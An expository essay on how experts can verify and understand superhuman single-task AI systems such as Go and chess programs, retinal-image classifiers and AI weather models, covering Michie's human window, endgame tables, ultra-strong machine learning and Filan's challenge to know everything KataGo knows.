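# How domain experts can check that they understand a superhuman single-task AI system

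## What superhuman single-task systems are and what checking them can mean

A superhuman single-task system is an AI system that does one well-defined task better than the best human experts and does little else. Go and chess programs are the best-known examples. Others classify medical images or forecast the weather. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) distinguishes these instruments, for which people choose the problem, the design and the training objective, from general-purpose systems that take an open research problem and work out for themselves how to solve it.

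Domain experts are the natural judges of a superhuman single-task system. These are people with recognised skill in the task itself, such as grandmasters or ophthalmologists, rather than specialists in AI. They have difficulty judging the system because it does the task better than they do. For example, a grandmaster who thinks a chess program's move is a blunder is usually wrong.

In Go, the gap between top players and programs is easy to measure. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals, by four games to one in March 2016 (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Ten years later Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start in three games against the open-source program KataGo. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking; Shin had five hours. He lost the first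 game, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), and won the other two, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that two stones roughly make up the difference.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network to identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. They trained it on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it was correct for 86.5% of the photographs they had held back for testing. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, note that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

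AI weather models are the third example. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center's yearly assessment of its own forecasts, found that Google DeepMind's model was slightly better than the Center's forecasters at predicting storms' paths 12 to 72 hours ahead in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Lowry (2026) gives preliminary 2026 figures in which the model's errors in predicting paths five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than the forecasters'. The model and the forecasters were about equally good at predicting storms' strength.

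"Superhuman" describes a system's performance on a particular task, and it means only that the system does better than people. If experts can do no better than guess at a task, even a mediocre classifier is superhuman at it.

### How these systems produce an answer

A modern Go or chess program has three parts. The policy network is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training. It takes a board position and gives each move a probability of being the one to play. The value network takes the same position and estimates how the game will end. Tree search uses both networks to look ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move.

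AlphaGo had two separate networks. Its successor, AlphaZero, merges them into one network with two outputs (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*), and KataGo does the same. Given a position $s$, a network with weights $\theta$ computes $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of move probabilities and $v$ is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).

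1. Start from the current position and walk down the tree of possible continuations. At each step prefer moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits.
2. On reaching a position the search has not yet examined, run the network on it to get a fresh $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$.
3. Carry that $v$ back up the path and fold it into the averages of the moves that led there.
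4. Repeat, many thousands of times, and then play the move with the most visits.

AlphaZero got through about 80,000 chess positions a second this way, against 70 million for Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the day, and did not lose once in a hundred games between them. It learned by playing itself from random weights, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. After each game, training adjusted the weights to make the following quantity smaller:

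$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of search visits that each move received. The first term moves the value estimate towards $z$, the second moves the policy towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the last keeps the weights small, so no term rewards the network for having reasons that a person could follow.

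How a system's skill is divided between its network and its search matters to experts, because the search leaves a record. A grandmaster can read the lines that a program examined and sometimes find a complete explanation, such as that a move wins a rook in four moves. But most lines stop well before the end of the game, at a position that the network has scored with a number, and the record doesn't show how the network produced that number. The network's share of the skill is also large. According to the textbook *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), AlphaGo's policy network, playing its top-rated move without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the best open-source Go programs of its time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's policy network without search is competitive with top professionals.

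Older chess programs were easier to inspect. The 2016 version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored a position by adding up features that people had written down, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. *Go Google Go* (2016), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, said a month before the Lee Sedol match that one could work through a chess program's code to find out why it had made a surprising move, but that with AlphaGo "we'll have no clue why". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on AI risk, says that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could have explained what every number inside it meant. This is a slightly generous account of their understanding, since knowing what each number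 means is not the same as following millions of them at once, but the older programs did differ in kind from systems like AlphaGo.

An image classifier does no search, so it leaves even less to read. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue. The first layer of the network slides small filters across the grid, multiplying and adding neighbouring numbers, to produce new grids that mark where simple patterns such as edges appear. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) built a retinal network, described in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, that turns the picture into a list of 1,536 numbers. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, once for "male" and once for "female", and the higher total is the answer. Anyone can check that last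 sum, but the 1,536 numbers are unlabelled, and networks of this type use tens of millions of weights to produce such numbers.

Weather models work on the same principle with a different output. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart, together with recent satellite images, and computes the next six hours. It then takes its output as input and repeats the step until it reaches fifteen days. Small random disturbances inside the network produce 64 different forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is. The model does not solve the equations of physics, but physics still shapes its forecasts because most of its training data are past states of the atmosphere that a physics-based model helped to reconstruct.

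None of these systems derives its answer from a sentence, a rule or a list of reasons that an expert could inspect. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that this makes forecasters uncomfortable "because we like to know why you're getting the right answer".

### Three things an expert may try to establish

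An expert who checks such a system may want to establish any of three things, listed here from weakest to strongest. The first is that the system's answers are good. The second is that it does not rely on a particular fault, such as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. The third is that the expert understands the system's reasoning as a whole. The retinal classifier shows that an expert can establish a weaker claim without establishing a stronger one.

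A system can give good answers and still rely on a shortcut or have a weakness that others can exploit. An accuracy of 86.5% at identifying sex from retinal photographs does not rule out a shortcut, because networks can also estimate age from the retina. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average error was 3.26 years. If the men in a collection of photographs happened to be older than the women, a network could beat chance at identifying sex by detecting age alone. Test photographs from the same collection would not expose this, but photographs from elsewhere might. When Korot and colleagues tried their network on patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea (the centre of the retina) and 69.4% for eyes with disease there.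 The difference is a useful clue to where the signal lies, but it does not settle which features the network uses. Korot and colleagues could not look inside the network to find out, because they had used a commercial service that picks the network's design automatically. A clearer example of good performance hiding a weakness is KataGo, which plays Go far above human level but has lost to opponents trained only to exploit it.

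A system's reasoning can remain obscure even after a known shortcut has been mostly removed. In their 2025 study of patients with diabetic eye disease, Delavari and colleagues selected 2,967 retinal photographs so that the men and women matched in ethnicity, severity of disease, blood sugar and, to within two years on average, age. Those differences could then give a network little help in telling men from women, but it still did so with 69% accuracy. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men, but "the specific features driving this behaviour remain unclear".

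Understanding a model also doesn't make its answers good. The National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no information about the present atmosphere. That model is easy to understand, yet the Center treats a forecast that is only as accurate as the model's as having zero skill.

### Faithfulness and simulatability

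Claims to understand a system need testing, and the two main ideas for doing so are faithfulness and simulatability. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the system actually computes, rather than merely sounding plausible. Simulatability is how well a person who has studied the system can predict its output on new cases.

The retina again shows why faithfulness needs a separate term. Yamashita and colleagues measured 42 features by conventional means, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina at nine places. A simple statistical formula based on these features correctly identifies the sex of 80.4% of people over forty. The formula is an intelligible account of how one could tell a man's retina from a woman's, but it may not describe what a neural network does. Delavari and colleagues had raised this objection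 in 2023 to earlier work of this kind, because clinicians had picked the features from what they already knew. Heat maps have the opposite weakness. They come from the network itself, but they show only which parts of the image influence it, so an ophthalmologist has to supply an explanation of what matters about those parts.

A description can be faithful without being simulatable, and vice versa. A complete list of a network's weights is as faithful as a description can be, but nobody could use it to predict the network's behavior in their head. A professional Go player who has played thousands of games against KataGo may guess its next move fairly often without any idea of how KataGo chooses it.

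Simulatability also has a limit, because a person who could predict every move of a superhuman Go program could play those moves and be as strong as the program. An expert who remains weaker therefore cannot fully simulate the program unaided, so any realistic test has to cover a limited range of positions or let the expert use tools. As a rough indication of the gap, 羊城晚报 reports that Shin's moves match the AI's suggestion 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%. This figure is only a rough substitute for a prediction test, since Shin was choosing moves to win and not trying to guess the program's.

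### Why ordinary peer review fails

The usual way to check expert work is to have another expert redo it and compare the results, which relies on the reviewer being about as good as the author. Suppose instead that a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a human reviewer manages 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors, and the reviewer gets 35 of those cases right. But the reviewer also gets 285 of the system's 950 correct cases wrong. The two therefore disagree 320 times, and the system is right in 89% of those disagreements. Siding with the reviewer each time would introduce about eight errors for each one removed.

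When a reviewer performs at chance, as ophthalmologists do on the retinal task, the system is as likely to be right when the reviewer disagrees as when the reviewer agrees, so the comparison provides no information about whether the system is right. Assuming that the reviewer's and the system's mistakes are unrelated is also optimistic. If both tend to fail on the same blurred photographs, the reviewer will catch fewer than 35 of the 50 errors, and agreement between the two will be weaker evidence that the system is right.

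The best-known move in computer Go, AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, illustrates the problem. It surprised the commentators, who almost unanimously thought no human would play it. Dean describes how DeepMind's engineers found that the program had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. A referee comparing the move with their own choice would have marked it as a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

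Some tasks have an answer key, so a reviewer can check the system's answers without being skilled at the task. Cangialosi and colleagues measure the distance between a hurricane's forecast position and its real one, and a prediction of a patient's sex can be checked against the patient's record. In Go, the result of a game depends on some two hundred moves together, so it doesn't show whether any single move was good. Even when there is an answer key, it measures only the quality of the answers. Human referees can also read an author's argument and look for a bad step, which they can often find even if they couldn't have written the argument themselves. A network that outputs only a move or a score gives them no argument to read.

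### The main views

Proposals for what experts should ask for instead vary widely in ambition. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, held that machine knowledge should come in a form that experts can use, inside what he called the human window: the range of programs whose demands on memory and calculation a human mind can meet. A more ambitious proposal is to take the superhuman system as it is and reconstruct everything it knows. Others treat teaching as the test, arguing that experts who get better at the task after studying the system must have learned something real. Researchers have tried this with the retinal classifier. Auditors have the narrower aim of finding particular faults, for example by checking whether a weather model's output respects known physics. Others would rely on tested performance, as chess players already do with their engines. "We trust the move because the engine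 wins", as Jeannot puts it, with some regret. The strictest view is to use only what people can check directly, such as an answer that comes with a certificate. A certificate is extra output, such as a formal proof, that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer without trusting its source.

Much of the disagreement is about factual questions. Does a system lose strength when its builders keep it simple enough to follow? How far do good test results carry over to untested situations, or to an opponent looking for weaknesses? Can anyone show that an explanation matches what the network computes? Do explanations help people catch a system's errors, or mainly make them more willing to accept its answers?

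## Donald Michie's demand that machine knowledge be usable by experts

Michie thought that a machine whose decisions experts cannot follow is a hazard even when the decisions are right. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) imagine two supervisors who must take over an automatic control system if it malfunctions. The system does something that looks wrong to them. It may have broken down, or it may have found a better action than any they know. If it cannot explain its decision, they cannot tell which, so they risk either stopping a sound machine or letting a faulty one run.

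Their main industrial example was a steel mill that the Dutch company Hoogovens automated in 1975, after which output fell. Van Emden and Vellino write in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that the operators were at first tempted to intervene when the computer was controlling the line more accurately than they could. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to intervene when they should have. Michie and Johnston add that the operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the programs and sometimes left their posts unmanned. The case supports Michie only in part, because the new design also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see it.

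Michie and Johnston thought that adding explanations to a finished program would not solve the problem, because a program that does not work with the experts' concepts has nothing to put into their terms. They wanted designers to build the machine around those concepts from the start. They accepted that it would then perform less well, arguing that computers were getting cheaper and people were not. They limited the demand to complex or responsible work. A scheduling program of modest complexity could remain a black box, but they thought society might one day refuse to certify an impenetrable system that many people depended on.

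The argument about price holds when a system loses speed, because better hardware makes up for it. It is weaker when the system loses accuracy, because cheaper computers do not make up for a wrong diagnosis or a bad hurricane forecast.

### Endgame tables

Michie studied the problem in chess endings, where a machine's skill can be beyond doubt. An endgame table is a database giving the perfect result and move for every chess position with a few pieces left. The one that he wrote about most covers king and queen against king and rook. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ways, or about 15 million. Counting rotations and mirror images as one position divides this by roughly eight, and either side may be to move, which leaves a little under four million positions. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed all of them by working backwards from finished games:

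1. Find every position in which the player to move is checkmated, and mark it as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass marks nothing new. The positions still unmarked are draws.

A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, which the programmer solves first. To get the best move as well as the result, the program also records the distance to checkmate. Let $M(p)$ be the positions that a legal move can reach from $p$, and let "won" and "lost" refer to the player whose turn it is. Then

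$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \text{ is checkmate} \\ 1 + \min\{d(q) : q \in M(p),\ q \text{ lost}\} & \text{if } p \text{ is won} \\ 1 + \max\{d(q) : q \in M(p)\} & \text{if } p \text{ is lost but not yet checkmate} \end{cases}$$

The winner takes the shortest route and the loser the longest.

This is the clearest example of perfect skill without an explanation. Anyone can check an entry by comparing it with the entries one move away. But the only reason to prefer a move is that the others take longer to win or throw away the win, and the only evidence for that is more entries. The procedure never uses an idea such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie and Johnston compare it to a schoolchild who finds square roots difficult, so squares every likely number in advance and reads the list backwards to find a root.

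At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters to play the queen's side against his table: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent. Every position they faced was winning, but they failed to win in many attempts. Players learn never to separate the king and rook when defending, but the table did so repeatedly and still avoided defeat. When Berliner and Day asked about its strategy, Thompson could say only that the moves were in the table. This informal demonstration involved only two players, but it suggests that the masters' knowledge of the ending was partly knowledge of how people defend it.

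*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report to the US Army, describes a more deliberate study that gave an expert time to learn. The expert was A. J. Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie considered the world's foremost scholar of chess endings. Roycroft studied king and two bishops against king and knight, for which Thompson had supplied a complete table, and the researchers later tested his play. He could not master the whole ending, but they judged that he had achieved at least partial mastery.

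They then moved to a harder ending, king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines from the table and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed this to awe at the difficulty, though grandmasters may ignore a questionnaire for other reasons. They also needed to check the table, and the only way they knew was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two.

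### The human window

A table is opaque because it gives too little information, only a move. A pure search to the end of the game is opaque because it gives too much. The program can print every line it examined, but this may run to a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston placed programs on a scale from heavy storage and little calculation to little storage and heavy calculation. The human window is the narrow band between these extremes.

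Van Emden and Vellino describe the human window as the overlap of two conditions. A program is human-intelligible if a person can see why it is correct, and human-executable if a person could carry it out. A pure search meets only the first condition, since it consists of the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but nobody can carry it out in their head. A table meets only the second, since anyone could look up moves in a printed copy, but the entries make no sense.

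The ending of king and pawn against king is small enough to show all three kinds of program. A table from 1977 has 98,304 entries for it, which is 24 squares for the pawn (the left and right halves of the board mirror each other) times 64 for each king. Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black's king is on e8, and White is to move. The table gives a king move, and nothing connects that entry with the next one. A search has to play out the alternatives. White needs about five moves to promote the pawn and Black makes four in between, so with four legal moves a turn there are $4^9$, or 262,144, lines to examine before the pawn becomes a queen, and checkmate takes more moves after that.

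A chess player instead uses the rule that a king on the sixth rank, directly in front of its own pawn, wins no matter whose move it is, unless the pawn is on the edge of the board. This rule replaces up to 192 entries in the table (three files for the pawn and 64 squares for the black king) and needs no search. It also points to a reason: the king controls the squares the pawn has to cross. With a few more rules like this, a person can play the whole ending.

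Harder endings need some search as well as rules, and concepts reduce the amount of search. An expert can divide the queen-against-rook ending into stages, each with its own goal. If a win takes $d$ turns with $b$ choices at each, a full search examines about $b^d$ lines, while searching $k$ equal stages separately examines only about $k \cdot b^{d/k}$. With ten choices, twelve turns and three stages, that is 30,000 lines instead of a trillion.

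Van Emden and Vellino argue that programs with concepts can also run on the cheapest computers. They plot every program for a task by the memory and processor time it needs, and discard any that needs more of both than another program does. The remaining programs form a curve that bends towards zero, because a little extra memory greatly speeds up a pure search, a little compression greatly shrinks a table, and both methods then give diminishing returns. Computers of a given price form a curve that bends the other way. The cheapest computer that can do the task is at the point where the two curves touch. This point is near the middle of the programs' curve, among those that use rules and stages.

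For queen against rook the saving is theoretical, as they acknowledge, because any computer on sale can hold the table. For the whole of chess the saving is real, because they use an estimate of $10^{50}$ legal positions, and no computer could store that table or finish the full search. Every strong chess program therefore lies between these two extremes, but a program there fits within the human window only when the task is small enough. AlphaZero, with its large network and fast search, is far more economical than either extreme and still exceeds human capacity for both storage and calculation.

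### Superarticulacy and the three criteria

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that tests in his Edinburgh laboratory showed how hard it is to elicit experts' concepts in order to put them into a machine. Experts were confident that they could state their own rules, but the more complex the skill, the less of it they could put into words. They mostly taught apprentices by example, so Michie proposed that computers learn the same way, by inferring explicit rules from an expert's decisions or from known outcomes.

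Michie's best evidence was a system for diagnosing nineteen soybean diseases, which Ryszard Michalski and colleagues built at the University of Illinois in the 1970s. They constructed one set of rules by interviewing Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in these diseases, and a computer inferred another from 307 diagnosed plants. Jacobsen's rules correctly diagnosed 83% of 376 new plants, and the computer's rules correctly diagnosed all but one. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93%, then gave them up and adopted the computer's as his reference.

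Michie (1986), in *The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*, gave the name "superarticulacy" to a machine's ability to state the rules of a skill more completely than the people who have the skill. In the soybean case, the intelligible rules were also the most accurate available. If superarticulacy were common, experts would not have to choose between a strong machine and an intelligible one.

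But explicit rules are not always intelligible. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan used a similar method on the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. The task was to recognise positions in which the knight's side would lose the knight or be checkmated within three single moves. His program took 34 seconds to produce a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the position, from 715 examples, each described by 49 features. The tree was accurate and ran five times faster than the best search program he could write. It had only 84 tests, but a chess master could make no sense of any part of it, which Michie calls "a total blackout".

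Michie's remedy was to divide a problem into a hierarchy of smaller ones and have the computer infer a short rule for each. WILLARD, a program built this way to forecast severe thunderstorms, had thirty such rules and could explain any forecast in terms of them. Michie says its forecasts compared favourably with those of the US national forecasting centre on a number of test cases. People had to choose the hierarchy, so the method depended on someone already having a good idea of how to divide the problem.

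In 1988 Michie turned the distinction between explicit and intelligible rules into three criteria for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out:

- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the system also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** the system also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do measurably better than they would have done by studying the data alone.

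Quinlan's tree meets the strong criterion but did not help the chess master. The soybean rules come closer to meeting the ultra-strong criterion, although Michie does not report a test of whether Jacobsen's own diagnoses improved. On their own, AlphaZero and the retinal classifier meet only the weak criterion, though researchers have since tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero.

### Whether people do better after reading a machine-made theory

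The ultra-strong criterion makes intelligibility measurable by experiment. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist who had worked on rule learning in Edinburgh in Michie's time, and his colleagues introduced a definition of comprehensibility in 2018. As *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reports it, a program's comprehensibility to a group of people is the average accuracy with which they can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and then putting it away. In the 2018 experiment, people could not reliably work out a concept about relations between things from examples alone, but they could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a computer had learned from examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

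A machine-made theory can also make people worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

where $C$ is the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone and $C_{ex}$ that of people who also received the explanation. A negative value means that the explanation did harm. To test this they disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing territory on three islands, so that participants would not simply rely on what they already knew. Everyone chose moves in fifteen positions, trained on nine more with the right answers shown, and then faced rotated and flipped versions of the first fifteen. One group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of rules that a program had learned.

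One of those rules illustrates what makes a theory usable. A player can win in two moves by making a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. An earlier program had learned an equally correct rule without the idea of a pair, but to apply it a player has to imagine every reply instead of counting pairs.

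Ai and colleagues proposed two conditions for a helpful theory. It must take clearly less mental work to apply than solving the problem from the basic rules, and it must be short enough to learn. They measured length by the number of theories that a learner would have to tell apart. For a theory of $n$ rules, each with at most $j$ conditions, written with $p$ predicates (basic terms such as "pair") and $m$ sentence patterns, this number is

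$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

With four rule patterns, two conditions per rule and five predicates, each additional rule multiplies the number of possible theories by 500. People who received a theory that met both requirements did significantly better than those who taught themselves, while people who received a theory that didn't meet those requirements did significantly worse.

Results since then have been mixed. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, report that in their 2023 study, explanations based on computer-learned rules helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method of sorting a list. In their 2025 trial, they taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the list of possible causes. Of 144 participants, 40 taught themselves from examples, 62 also read explanations that language models had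 written from computer-learned rules, and 42 read a human expert's short explanations of the same rules. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks. Among the 56 people who had done well on the first question, those who read the expert's explanations did better on circuits than those who taught themselves, but this was an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs repeating. Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations highly, so a good rating did not predict that people would learn from them.

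All of these experiments used problems that people can solve perfectly with practice, so they don't show what a grandmaster could learn from a theory of something no human player can do. The rules in these experiments were also translated directly from the program, so a correct translation was bound to be faithful to it. But a theory extracted from a neural network that plays Go might improve an expert's play and still misdescribe what the network computes, and the ultra-strong criterion would not reveal the error.

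### Domains that may have no compact theory

Michie's demand assumes that a machine's knowledge can be stated briefly enough to teach, but he came to doubt that this is always possible. In a lecture in Edmonton in May 1989, Michie (1989) argued that machine strategies are not necessarily explainable. He described a "complexity impasse" and limits to the theories people can construct and the solutions they can grasp. His example from outside chess was protein structure prediction.

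In one sense, every endgame table has a very short theory, because the rules of chess and the four steps for working backwards fit on a page and determine every entry. This theory is useless to a player because it takes too long to apply. A domain is beyond human grasp in Michie's sense if it has no theory that is both short enough to learn and quick enough to use, and nobody has a general way to prove this of a particular domain. If ten grandmasters do not reply, that shows only that they had no such theory readily available.

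Michie's response was to have machines find the theories. In 1988 Michie and Hayes-Michie said they aimed to have computers construct concepts for "ultra-complex" domains, where people have no effective concepts and cannot develop them unaided, and then teach those concepts to experts. They reported that two programs by Muggleton could already invent intermediate concepts, which people had previously had to do themselves. This approach might overcome the limits on what people can construct, but if a domain has no theory short enough for people to grasp, a machine cannot teach them one.

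Where no such theory exists, Michie and Johnston's 1984 position would keep the machine out of responsible work however well it performed. Roycroft's result suggests that a middle course is sometimes possible, since an expert may learn rules that cover part of a domain and rely on the table for the rest. This is safe only if the expert can recognise when a position falls outside the rules.

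## The challenge to know everything a Go program knows

Michie wanted designers to build machines around concepts that experts already have. In a 2021 post on an online forum, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed that people instead take the strongest machine as it is and learn what it has learned. His challenge was to know literally everything that the best available Go program knows about Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo. Filan thought people might need to understand the computations inside neural networks in order to build very capable ones safely, and he wanted a concrete task to practise on.

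The challenge is to understand the best Go program, so understanding last year's program does not count if a stronger one has replaced it. In practice, this favours a method that people can rerun on each new network over a hand-made explanation of one network. Filan did offer a "silver medal" for understanding any program that was the best at some point after he wrote. Entrants may choose any version of KataGo about as strong as the top one. They may also build their own program that is easier to understand, provided that no other program is stronger. This option would have pleased Michie, because the program would be intelligible without being weaker.

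Filan chose Go partly because he wanted to get better at it and partly because Go programs plan. Most work on interpreting networks had dealt with perception, such as the detectors for visual patterns in image classifiers. Go also gives people somewhere to start, because they know the symmetries of the board, can work out perfect play late in the endgame and can see how a program rates any position. Entrants would also have to decide what it means for a network to know something, and Filan thought it was worth making them do so.

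Filan named two signs of success. One is being able to predict how the program will respond to a new strategy without trying it out. His example was mimic Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. The other is being able to write a new program that plays just like the original, without copying its numbers. He said he would be surprised if all this took less than ten person-years.

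### Objections to the challenge

The commenter interstice doubted that the program's knowledge could be compressed enough for a person to hold in mind. Much of it might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board that happens to predict the winner. Someone could understand every feature and still have no rule to replace the 20,000 weights, because the only reason for their values may be that they work best. Endgame tables raise the same problem.

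The figure of 20,000 was only an illustration, and some of the detail in a network's weights may not be knowledge of Go at all. Donald Hobson, another commenter, pointed out that a second program trained from a different random starting point would play about as well but choose different moves in many positions. If rounding off the weights leaves a program just as strong, the lost digits contained nothing important about the game. The objection applies only to what is left after removing such accidents, and nobody knows how much that is. Hobson's point also makes Filan's second sign of success too strict as worded, because a program that plays *just like* the original would have to reproduce its accidents too. Filan replied that he would accept an inexact description if it captured all the relevant details.

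Other commenters objected to the word "know". A person can remember and describe the mistake that lost a game, but a network that loses in training may keep only a small change in its weights. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, compared a trained network's knowledge of Go to a dog's knowledge of running, and doubted that anyone could turn an athlete's instincts into a list of statements. Filan replied that the statements could be as simple as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo thought this amounted to reviving the rule-based AI of earlier decades. Quinlan's decision tree, which baffled a chess master, was a list of statements of this kind.

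It is also unclear which part of a program has the knowledge. The weights stay fixed during a game, but the search finds things about the position that the network alone would miss. One commenter imagined a program that starts out knowing less about Go than a beginner, then trains itself for a million years before making its first move. Filan answered that a program may know different things at different times, so an entrant should learn what it always knows and have a quick way to find out the rest.

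The last objection was that a person could know everything the program knows only by being the program. Hobson argued that nobody can work out exactly what the program will play if the computation is far too long to do by hand and there is no much shorter way to get the same moves. A person might still know the principles, just as people can understand long division without being able to divide hundred-digit numbers in their heads. A commenter called gjm gave the example of the *ponnuki*, a Go shape in which four stones form a diamond around an empty point. A player may know that the shape is valuable and which nearby stones reduce its value, but calculating its exact value on a particular board may require the network's own arithmetic.

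### Weaker versions

Several commenters suggested easier goals. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, described a "lazy" version that would require only a system that can answer any question about what the program knows, or a written record of all of it. The record could be enormous, as long as a person could read any single part. An endgame table easily meets this goal because each entry is a plain statement, such as "White wins from this position." An expert could use such a record to verify any claim they looked up, but this would not show that anybody understands the whole record or that there is a reason behind any entry.

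Nisan, another commenter, wanted a system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it, but thought no person could know all of this at once. An expert could test such a system by asking why a move is good, changing the stones the explanation mentions and seeing whether the program still plays the move. gjm suggested that explanations of different moves should also fit into one reasonably consistent framework, which would make invented explanations harder to sustain. But experts can test only what they think to ask about, and an explanation can pass many such tests without describing the program's own reasoning.

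Nisan also asked whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year course for professionals. It might, because the course could leave out information that isn't knowledge, and professionals already have concepts that would shorten the rest. If the students became stronger, the course would meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, though the same doubt would remain about whether it described KataGo's own method. Their improvement also wouldn't show that the course was complete, since professionals could close half the gap between themselves and KataGo and still lack the knowledge needed to close the other half.

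### Scoring predictions of the program's moves

Another commenter proposed to measure knowledge of the program by how well a person predicts its moves, using the Brier score. The person gives each legal move $i$ a probability $p_i$. Let $o_i$ be 1 for the move that the program then plays and 0 for the others. The score for the position is

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

and the final score is the average over many positions. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

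Suppose a professional puts 70% on one move and 30% on another. If the program plays the first, the score is $(0.7-1)^2 + (0.3-0)^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. If it plays the second, the score is $0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98$, which is hardly better than the 0.996 for a guess spread evenly over 250 legal moves. The score rewards professionals for reporting their uncertainty honestly. If the program plays the first move 70% of the time and the second 30%, the professional's average is $0.7 \times 0.18 + 0.3 \times 0.98 = 0.42$, compared with 0.60 for claiming to be certain of the first move.

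This is more informative than counting correct guesses, but anyone can get a perfect score of zero by running a second copy of the program with the same settings and random numbers. The copy always plays the same move as the original, so its owner can put 100% on that move without knowing anything about Go. Tracing through the program's code by hand gives the same result more slowly. A person could also choose easy positions, in which every strong program would play the same move. If the rules forbid copying the weights, an entrant could train a new network to imitate KataGo's games. That network might predict KataGo's moves well, but it would be just as hard to understand.

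Banning all computers would close these loopholes, but entrants would then have to match the program's style as well as its strength to get a perfect score. The commenter who proposed the test thought both versions were too restrictive to be useful for AI safety. Filan would have allowed help from a program the entrants had written themselves, as long as it was not just a copy. The test would then be only as reliable as the judgement that the entrants understand their own program.

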